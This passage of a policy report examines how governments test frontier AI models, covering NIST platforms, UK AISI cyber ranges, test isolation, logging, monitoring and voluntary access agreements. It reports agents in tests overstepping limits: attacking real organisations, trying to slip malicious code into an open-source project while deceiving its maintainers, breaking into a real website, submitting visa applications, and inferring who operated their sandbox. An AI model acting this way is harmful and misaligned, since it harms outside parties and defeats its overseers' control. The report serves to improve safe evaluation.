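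| Human genome variant curation | Decide whether all the genetic variants listed for an image are correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety event recognition | Decide whether three video frames show an event such as an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost, which weights misses and false alarms | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

Lower is better on all three metrics, and the model did badly on at least one. If the average error rate is the mean of the false alarm and miss rates, as its name suggests, tossing a coin would score 0.5, and the model did worse. The quantum dot score may be just as poor. The model has to give three probabilities, and if NIST averages the squared error over all three, always answering one third for each would score at most 0.22. On the video test, the top of the interval is more than three times the bottom, so the true figure is still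 very uncertain even after 3,000 trials.

NIST presumably ran the example model to test the platform, not to measure what AI could do in 2026. In mid-August, the month when Kelley had reported the first evaluations would start, the results page still listed no other model. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, since the platform includes so few.

AITE measures performance. None of its first three tests examines whether a model would help someone make a weapon, withstand an attacker or act against its user's wishes. Even the public safety test concerns emergencies that a camera may have filmed, not dangers from the model. Kelley describes AITE as a vehicle for "AI model safety analysis", but NIST doesn't claim this in its announcement. So far, AITE doesn't serve the safety purpose that Biden gave testbeds in his order.

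A data provider could in principle submit a set of questions about pathogens, and NIST could run them on the same platform. But NIST would have to rethink the leaderboard, because criminals could use it to choose a model. It would also need to consider what the models could do during the test. A model that only labels pictures poses little danger of escaping, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the program's launch followed reports that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's platform.

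### Face recognition, ARIA and Dioptra

NIST has long run tests like AITE's. It began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, and by 2021 it had run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems. The closest precedent is its Face Recognition Vendor Test, which measures competing companies' algorithms.

These evaluations mostly measured accuracy, but NIST later used the face recognition programme to measure how errors differed between demographic groups. Because a false match can lead the police to the wrong person, these measurements were also evidence about a harm. AITE could develop in the same way. The genome test, for example, could report errors separately for people of different ancestry if the data allowed it.

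Face recognition testing is only a partial precedent, because a face recognition algorithm performs one task and a general-purpose model performs thousands. NIST wrote in 2021 that it did not believe a single evaluation could measure all of AI. That is one reason AITE needs hundreds of tests, and why a model's score on any one of them is weak evidence of its overall quality.

ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which NIST launched in May 2024, focuses less on accuracy than on what happens when people use a system. It has three levels of testing: model testing, which checks whether an application can do what its developer claims; red-teaming; and field testing, in which people use the application much as they would in everyday life. The pilot used harmless substitutes for risky tasks. In one, an application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, which requires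 the same kind of guardrail as protecting confidential information.

Field testing can reveal problems that no fixed set of questions would, such as users misreading a correct answer. But the organisers have to recruit people, supervise them and analyse long conversations, so they can't repeat the test for every new version of a model. Using a stand-in task also raises the problem of validity again, because an application that doesn't reveal the end of a television series might still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

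Dioptra is NIST's free software for simulating attacks on a model. Users download it and supply the model and data themselves, so they don't have to share either. But no independent party runs the test, and a company can keep an embarrassing result to itself. That makes Dioptra better suited to finding and fixing weaknesses than to convincing anyone else that a model is sound.

### Open or classified facilities

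To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons would work, a tester has to compare it with the right answer, which is often classified. Government testers can use national security information in their evaluations, which private testers usually can't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, listed this among the advantages of government testers in 2024.

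The U.S. Energy Department's weapons laboratories already have classified computers and staff with security clearances, so the department can draw on both to build its testbeds for nuclear, chemical and biological threats.

Secrecy makes a test harder to run, because few AI specialists have the necessary security clearances and the testers may have to copy the model onto a network with no outside connection. It can also make failures harder to fix, because the developer may learn that its model failed without learning which answers were dangerous.

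Nuclear risk justifies these costs better than chemical or biological risk does. Much of the knowledge needed to misuse chemistry or biology is in scientific journals, and the main worry is that a model might help an amateur put it together. University scientists without clearances can help test for that. Scale AI could publish its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, but a realistic test of nuclear weapon design would have to stay secret.

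A builder can also use both kinds of facility. An open test could screen many models cheaply, and only those that scored well would go on to the classified facility. The cutoff score should be low enough to send doubtful cases on too, because the experts would never see a dangerous model that the open test cleared.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone. Its builders must decide whether to plant a way for attackers to get in.

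AISI planted an attack route in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. Because the builders knew the route, they could score partial progress and knew that a model that failed had missed something it could have found.

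AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that carries out sensitive commercial research. Real companies don't deliberately leave a route for intruders, so AISI left out the planted route and added stronger security controls, consulting Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the design. Experts spent five months building the range and expected it to last for some time, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

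AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

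The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. At that price, the invented criminal group in the earlier specification could afford 59 attempts instead of 20, and the highest acceptable success rate would fall from 3.4% to about 1.2%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Leaving out the planted route makes a success more impressive, because the model has to discover weaknesses that the builders didn't know about. It also makes a failure harder to interpret: if all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether they lacked the skill or the network had no way in. A builder might run both kinds of range, one with a planted route to measure progress and one without to see what a model can find for itself.

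Zero Energy was still probably easier to attack than a real company. It had no security team watching for intruders, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. That was right for a test of underlying capability, but a member of the public might not get the same results with the released model.

Cyber ranges commonly lack defenders, which is a weakness. AISI has said that its ranges have no defensive software and no penalties for setting off alerts, so a model doesn't need to avoid detection. A builder could add automated defences that cut off an intruder after a set number of alerts. This would make the test fairer, but the score would then depend on how good the defences were, and no single setting represents both a bank and a village water company.

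Repeating the test doesn't fix the set-up error if every run starts with the same advantage. Twelve successes out of twelve then show only that the model can reliably break in from that starting point. AISI could correct the error and rerun the models to see how much it mattered. Another team should also check a range's configuration before the first run, when mistakes are easy to fix. Even with these reservations, the result is strong evidence of a large advance, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

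### Isolation from the internet

Human attackers can download tools and look things up, so a test without internet access may underestimate what a model could do for them. AISI therefore gave the models internet access when it compared two cyber ranges in July 2026. It did 122 runs across seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off.

In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom spotted the code and rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

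The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the set of virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. No comparable barrier protected anyone outside AISI.

AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough. Mistakes in the instructions also contributed. Some instructions wrongly led the agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task within its intended scope. The prompt named the networks they could attack and some that were off limits, but nobody told them how they could use the internet. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

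A builder can also leave a network open by accident. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, meant to isolate its exercises from the internet, but it acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that access was available. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website (OpenAI, 2026). The model had been told that it was offline, and it broke into the real site, apparently by mistake.

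Builders can take simple precautions against such accidents. Before each run, a small program inside the test network can try to reach the outside world, and the run should not start if the program succeeds. Builders can also give fictional companies addresses with endings such as ".test" and ".example", which internet standards reserve for such purposes, so the addresses can never belong to a real website.

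For most tests, a builder can supply much of what the internet offers without connecting to it. AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools, and it could have copied the common ones onto a server inside the range. If agents need something from outside, the network can allow connections to a short list of addresses and block the rest. This loses some realism, because a real attacker could also look up a flaw published that morning. Testers can compensate by setting a lower threshold, which seems much better than exposing strangers to an agent whose safeguards are off.

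Isolation also makes results more reliable. In the July test, one agent left material on a public site, and agents in other runs found and used it. The testers could reset their own machines between runs but not the internet, so the runs were not independent, and a second team could not have recreated the same conditions.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them, and it was resuming most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access now needs a specific justification. AISI had already used finer controls in all its other evaluations, so it could apply an existing method.

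### Notifying outsiders

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began. They stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. Before publishing its report, AISI notified GitHub, where the agents had been active. The two also worked together before publication to remove what the agents had left behind and contact the users they had approached. AISI also planned an outside review by METR.

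OpenAI heard about its model's part in the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery. AISI had 122 runs to examine and may have wanted to confirm the facts first, but a short early warning would have let any other testers running the same model under similar conditions that week check for themselves. Irregular told OpenAI about its own incident on 29 July. OpenAI has since said it will review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when a test must stop, and how testers report incidents.

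Before the first run, a builder should decide whom to notify, and when, if a test affects someone else's system. Testers should tell the system's owners at once, even before they know what happened, because the owners can close accounts and restore files. They should tell the model's developer the same day, since the developer knows who else is testing the model. A public account can wait until someone has read the logs. If a test needs the live internet, its traffic should come from an address labeled with the tester's name and phone number, so that anyone who notices something odd can call.

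### Logs

A test environment should record every instruction, answer, command and network connection, along with the time and the versions of the model and software. Others need these records to repeat a test, and testers need them to find out what went wrong. After the July incident, AISI used software to search the transcripts of all its runs and had experts examine them by hand.

Someone also has to monitor the test while it runs. AISI's general security monitoring caught the July activity after the fact. A monitor designed for that evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. The builder has to decide which events stop a run automatically. Any connection to an address outside the approved list is a good candidate, because testers lose little by restarting a run that was stopped by mistake.

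The builder must store the logs where the agent can't read or alter them. This is a practical concern, since AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of its research activities, despite countermeasures. Logs of dangerous tests may include working attacks and companies' secrets, so the builder should protect them as carefully as the model.

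### Computing capacity, staff and cost

Running a cyber test can be cheap. Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000, though prices vary greatly between models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a run of The Last Ones that used 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

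The builder should allow for larger runs than today's, because AISI has found that models can do more when testers let them use more computing power. A facility that can run only short tests will underestimate what the models can do. If it runs the models on its own machines, it has to buy or rent enough hardware for the largest model it expects to test, and that hardware stands idle between tests. It can avoid this by paying a developer for each use, but then it has to send its test questions outside the facility.

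People are the bigger expense. AISI spent thousands of staff hours building its evaluations in its first year, according to its own *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. When its first chair arrived in June 2023, the government department responsible had one AI researcher. Within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, AISI reported at the time. A cyber range also needs network engineers, security specialists and people to repair it when a run breaks something.

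The American equivalent, CAISI, is in a weaker position. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. The article gives the unit's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News called the unit "tiny" the following month. AITE belongs to a different part of NIST, so these changes need not affect it directly. But a government that wants cyber ranges as demanding as Britain's will need to keep a specialist team together for years, because each range takes months to build and the best models may soon beat it.

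A test range remains useful after closed models solve it. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a model that can solve Zero Energy will be available to download some time in 2027. AISI can find out when that happens by testing each new open model on the range, which it will already have paid to build.

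## Getting access to models through voluntary agreements

Government testers need access to a model as well as a test environment. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but before release only the developer has it, and no federal law requires the company to share it. US government testers therefore rely on voluntary agreements with individual companies, and what they can learn depends heavily on the terms.

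### What a tester needs from a developer

Testers need access early enough that developers can still act on a bad result. But an early version may be weaker than the released product, because developers often keep training a model and improving its tools until shortly before release. Ideally, testers get an early version and then a near-final one, so they can check that nothing important has changed.

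The tester also needs a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed to measure what the model can do, because users regularly find ways around safeguards and anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards entirely. The tester still needs the ordinary version to find out how well the safeguards work.

Testers need enough computing power to make use of the time they are given. The quickest successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range took more than five hours. At six hours each, 100 attempts made one after another would take 25 days. Running ten at once would cut that to two and a half days, but the developer has to supply the capacity and lift the usage limits it sets for ordinary customers.

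The developer's engineers also know things the tester doesn't, such as which settings suit long tasks and how tools should report errors to the model. Without their help, a tester can mistake a badly configured model for a weak one. The tester still has to decide what to test, since a company that chose the tasks would in effect be assessing its own model.

Confidentiality terms have to protect both parties. The company wants to keep its unreleased model and methods from competitors, and the government wants to keep its test questions out of the company's training data. The agreement should also settle, before anyone knows the results, what the tester may publish. A reasonable clause would let the company remove trade secrets from a report but not change or veto its conclusions.

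Companies can also gain from these agreements. *'It feels like early COVID'*, Gold's CNN report on the government's disputes over AI, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A company can't check for that without access to the classified information.

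### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

President Biden obtained the first broad set of promises in July 2023, three months before he signed Executive Order 14110. Seven companies took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The aim, in words that ABC News quotes, was "safe, secure, and transparent development". The companies made eight commitments:

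- to have their own staff and outside experts test models for dangerous abilities before release;
- to share information about risks with governments, other companies and researchers;
- to protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- to give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities;
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
- to publish what their models can and can't do;
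- to research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
- to build AI that helps with major social problems.

The first commitment covered outside testing, but it let each company choose the testers and the terms. It gave the government no right to examine a model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made commitments about their most capable models. The group was more international than Biden's, with members from China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and France. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to state when a model's risks would become intolerable and how it would keep them below that point. If it couldn't, it was not to develop or deploy the model at all.

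The Seoul text is stricter than the White House one because it links a test result to a decision. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a cautious company could have to stop while a careless one with high thresholds continued without breaking its promise.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The agreements went further than the earlier promises because they gave a named government body access to major new models. Elon Musk's company xAI also signed one, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). At the time, Musk was leading a campaign to cut the federal workforce. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation, and it expected to lose people. Musk therefore had influence over whether the people who would test his company's models kept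 their jobs. The institute survived, partly because Congress and much of the industry supported it.

The institute became CAISI in June 2025, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI could now examine models from all the leading American developers except Meta. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

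Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) sets out the main terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed for national security tests, and testing can take place in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the taskforce CAISI chairs. The government shares what it learns so that companies can make "voluntary product improvements".

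On paper, these terms meet several of a tester's needs. But developers "may" provide a version without safeguards, so CAISI apparently can't insist on one. Any improvements are also "voluntary", so a company can read a worrying report and release the model unchanged. Digital Policy Alert mentions no minimum period of access and no right for CAISI to publish.

UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026), citing Politico, reports that CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Commerce secretary's directions under the 2025 action plan. Because CAISI has not published the old and new texts side by side, outsiders can't tell whether it gained or lost access.

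By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a lot for a small office. Some were on unreleased models, which shows that companies did give it access. The total is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were, because it counts a quick check of a public model the same as weeks of work on an unreleased one. CAISI also evaluates Chinese models that anyone can download, for which it needs no agreement. The total also doesn't show how often a result led a company to delay or change a release.

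CAISI deleted the announcement a few days later. Gold's sources say the White House requested this because the announcement would conflict with the executive order Trump was planning. The agreements seem to have remained in place, since Gold still counts them among CAISI's advantages as a point of contact for the companies.

### The framework under Executive Order 14409

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second route to unreleased models, for cyber capabilities only. The order sets out the main steps.

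1. A developer with a model in progress asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using the classified benchmarks. He first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
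3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the company's secrets and guard against misuse by its own staff.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers can exploit them.

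Suppose a company plans to give a model to its trusted partners on 31 March. The government could get access as early as 1 March. If testers found a serious problem on 25 March, the company would have six days to deal with it. It could also go ahead anyway, because the order sets no penalty for this. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

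The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order doesn't say how long partners should have the model before the public does. That period may matter more for defence than the government's access period, because hospitals, for example, need time to install a fix after someone finds a flaw. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the government access for one afternoon would still meet the order's terms.

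Step three provides access to models that are already covered, but the NSA can hardly decide whether a model is covered without running benchmarks on it. Presumably developers grant some access earlier or submit their own test results. The order leaves this to the framework, which the government has not published.

### What has happened since August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted the next day that the White House had not said when companies would start using the framework.

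Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during cyber tests, and OpenAI had reported the intrusion at Hugging Face. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that the White House had called a meeting with industry for 4 August. Rozen names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as invitees. An invitation doesn't show that a company has joined the framework, and the White House has not published a list of participants or designated models.

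People familiar with the matter told Gold that there was still a lot of confusion inside AI companies about what they were being asked to do, including which types of model the government would review. A White House official replied that the administration was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies to get the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covered the suit on 3 September. A week later, CBS News found that the framework was still not public. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government then released 132 pages of records with almost everything blacked out. Marcus could learn little from the first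 page except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been part of the discussion.

The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents. The Office of the National Cyber Director told the non-profit this in a letter, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The text was still unpublished at the start of November, three months after officials had finished it.

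It is also unclear which agency does the testing. The order gives the decision to the NSA's director, and some officials wanted the NSA to run the tests as well. Others told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules for handling sensitive information would complicate the work. Reuters reported that by October CAISI had some role in the framework.

The government's other actions make it harder to judge how voluntary the framework is. When officials worried about ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its most advanced model to government-approved partners. Both companies objected, and both models eventually went on wide release. A developer deciding whether to submit its next model will remember these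 interventions. Submitting it might earn the developer some goodwill, but would also give officials early access to the evidence they would need to block the release.

### Limits on CAISI since June 2026

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

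Gold's own reporting for CNN goes further, saying that after CAISI deleted the May announcement, it was told to step back, stop communicating with the public, and not meet with other agencies. Gizmodo's summary instead says CAISI was expected to keep working with other agencies. The restriction on meetings may have been brief or partial, but both accounts agree that CAISI was told not to publish reports. That ban was supposed to last only while the government implemented the order. ABC News found in November that CAISI was still not publishing, although the framework had been final since August.

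CAISI kept testing in private, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between the president's advisers.

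The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or the companies may have left out its findings because of the restrictions.

Part of the difference is due to funding. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan spread over two years brings its 2026 budget to about $15 million. AISI has nearly six times as much, by Transformer's estimate, and more than three times CAISI's staff of about 30. CAISI also keeps losing its leaders. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge, and his successor resigned in July.

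The plan to have senior staff report to the White House could make this better or worse. According to an official cited by Reuters, poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. Supporters told ABC News that the change could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political staff will soften findings to please the industry. The supporters have a point, since CAISI had little influence where it was. But if CAISI can't publish its results, nobody outside the government will be able to tell whether political staff have softened them.

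### Secret tests and published tests

Officials have good reasons to keep some details of their tests secret. Leaked test questions can end up in training data, and a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. Companies may also share more if they don't expect their failures to be made public.

These reasons apply mainly to test questions, working attacks and trade secrets, but critics of the framework mostly want other information disclosed. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, objects to "terms, criteria, and justifications" that only a few powerful people know. In a statement that Marcus printed, she argues that this secrecy invites corruption and leads to mistakes that outsiders could have caught.

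Publishing the criteria would carry a real risk, because a developer that knew the cutoff could tune a model to score just below it. But the order already lets agencies share their assessments with developers, so the companies best able to tune a model may know roughly where the cutoff is, while independent scientists and smaller competitors don't.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) discusses the effect on competition. Developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview of the framework, and a coalition from both left and right wants the government to publish it. AISI found that open-weight models match closed ones on cyber tasks within four to seven months, which suggests that their developers will soon need to know the procedure too. This weakens the argument officials might make for consulting only the few companies whose models are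 near the threshold. Early testing is especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Gold reports that some in Washington also defend the lack of fixed public rules as flexibility, since any detailed regime could soon be out of date. But a published procedure can still be changed. NIST regularly issues drafts, takes comments and revises them.

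ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the results with the public. The comparison is imperfect because criminals could use a high hacking score to choose a model, whereas a poor crash rating doesn't help anyone cause a crash. The British approach is a reasonable compromise because it lets readers judge the results without giving them the means to repeat the attack. AISI published how often OpenAI's models broke into Zero Energy and what the attempts cost, and it acknowledged the set-up error that made the test easier.

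The US government could do something similar while keeping its benchmark classified. Trump's order calls the benchmarking process classified but doesn't use that word for the framework with developers. Officials could keep the questions and the exact cutoff secret but publish who runs the tests, how long they have, how a company can dispute a decision and, after release, which models qualified. The case for hiding those rules seems weak, particularly when companies are supposed to follow them voluntarily.

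### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

The most systematic evidence is about the White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on it, using only what each had disclosed publicly.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%, so even the companies that disclosed something left a lot out.

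These scores measure only what companies disclose. A company with excellent security gets a zero if it says nothing about it, and a company can score well by describing policies it doesn't follow. This probably matters most for the security of model weights, since companies have good reason not to tell thieves how they guard them. The promises were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them, and some of the promises fit a company like OpenAI better than one that mainly builds products on other developers' models. The study is therefore weak evidence that companies broke their promises. It is much better evidence that the public couldn't check whether they had kept them, which is a serious defect when nobody enforces the promises.

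A company can also change its promise. Anthropic's safety policy had committed it since 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November criticised the decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). One defence of the change is that if a careful company pauses, less careful ones may overtake it. But competitors existed in 2023 too, and the commitment was valuable because it would hold even when pausing would hurt the company. The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks a company can't keep below its own threshold.

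Incident reports are another kind of evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 19 visa applications through a public website in August and one in May. The department processed none of them, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Anthropic came forward and published a report, but it told the department more than a month after the August applications and more than four months after the one in May. The delay looks worse if the company knew about the applications all along than if it had only just found them in its records.

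The White House responded that AI companies must report such incidents and fix the problems, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty for companies that don't report incidents. In practice, reporting may therefore still depend on companies' willingness to do it.

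Ten days earlier, on 29 September, Trump and technology executives had signed a voluntary safety pact. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It calls for each company to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to the commitment, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

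The external auditor improves on the 2023 commitments because someone outside the company will check its controls. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and in November ABC News noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. A future study like Wang's would still have to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

In November 2026 France brought together a partly different group. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate".

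The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Google and Meta had signed Trump's pact six weeks earlier, while Duball does not list Microsoft among that pact's signatories. The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Because each company can decide for itself when outside testing is appropriate, it would be very hard to show that a signatory had broken its promise.

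## Running a test and calculating what it shows

Testers can put the same questions to the same model twice and get different scores. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, reported a score of 21.4%. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for GLM-5.2. Some of the difference may be due to chance, and some may be due to any change in how the testers set up the model or scored its work.

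NIST's draft AI 800-2, a guideline on evaluations in which software grades the answers, covers such choices. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guideline's three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

In early December 2026, NIST's list of announcements still included no final version of the draft. Other governments are already using it. In July, nine countries and the European Union produced the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the draft and adds detail for independent evaluators. CAISI, now abbreviated CAISSI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a separate draft about measuring uplift, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*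 (2026).

### Choosing benchmarks and comparisons

The purpose of a test also determines which number to report. An average suits a buyer who wants to know how well a model usually performs. An agency worried about attacks on hospitals should care more about the model's best result across many tries.

The benchmark also has to be hard enough to separate strong models. Evaluators call a test "saturated" when it can no longer do this. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it gave three mathematics tests to that model and three American ones. All four models scored at least 90% on every test, so the tests were nearly saturated. On PortBench, a programming test, the same models' scores ranged from 41% to 78%.

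A score of 44% on PortBench means little without other models' scores. Testers can compare a model with the best one available, with older ones to see how far it lags, or with those that cost about the same. These comparisons measure different things, and a tester who picks one after seeing the scores can make almost any model look good or bad.

Human baselines need similar care. CAISI explains that GPQA-Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those experts therefore have a perfect score on it, so a fair human baseline would need new experts. For long tasks, time is often a better baseline than accuracy. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that the 32-step attack in The Last Ones would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, which gives readers some idea of how much a model has done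 when it completes the attack.

### Settings that change the score

The instructions in a prompt can affect a score more than the choice of model does. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplies, which asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. On each of those tests, the best and worst of the five models in CAISI's table were less than four points apart. The scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match their May scores to the nearest point, so CAISI apparently gave the new prompt only to GLM-5.2.

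The International Network recommends that evaluators always grade models in the same way, but choose prompts to suit the purpose of the test. Testers studying a particular prompt have to hold it constant, while those measuring the most a model can do should look for a prompt that suits that model. Tailoring prompts to each model is fair only if testers put similar effort into each one, and they rarely report how many hours they spent.

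If a tester tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the result on another avoids this. The International Network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though it says a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning. When CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 as an agent, it likewise used a development set to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then measured how often that attack worked on a separate test set.

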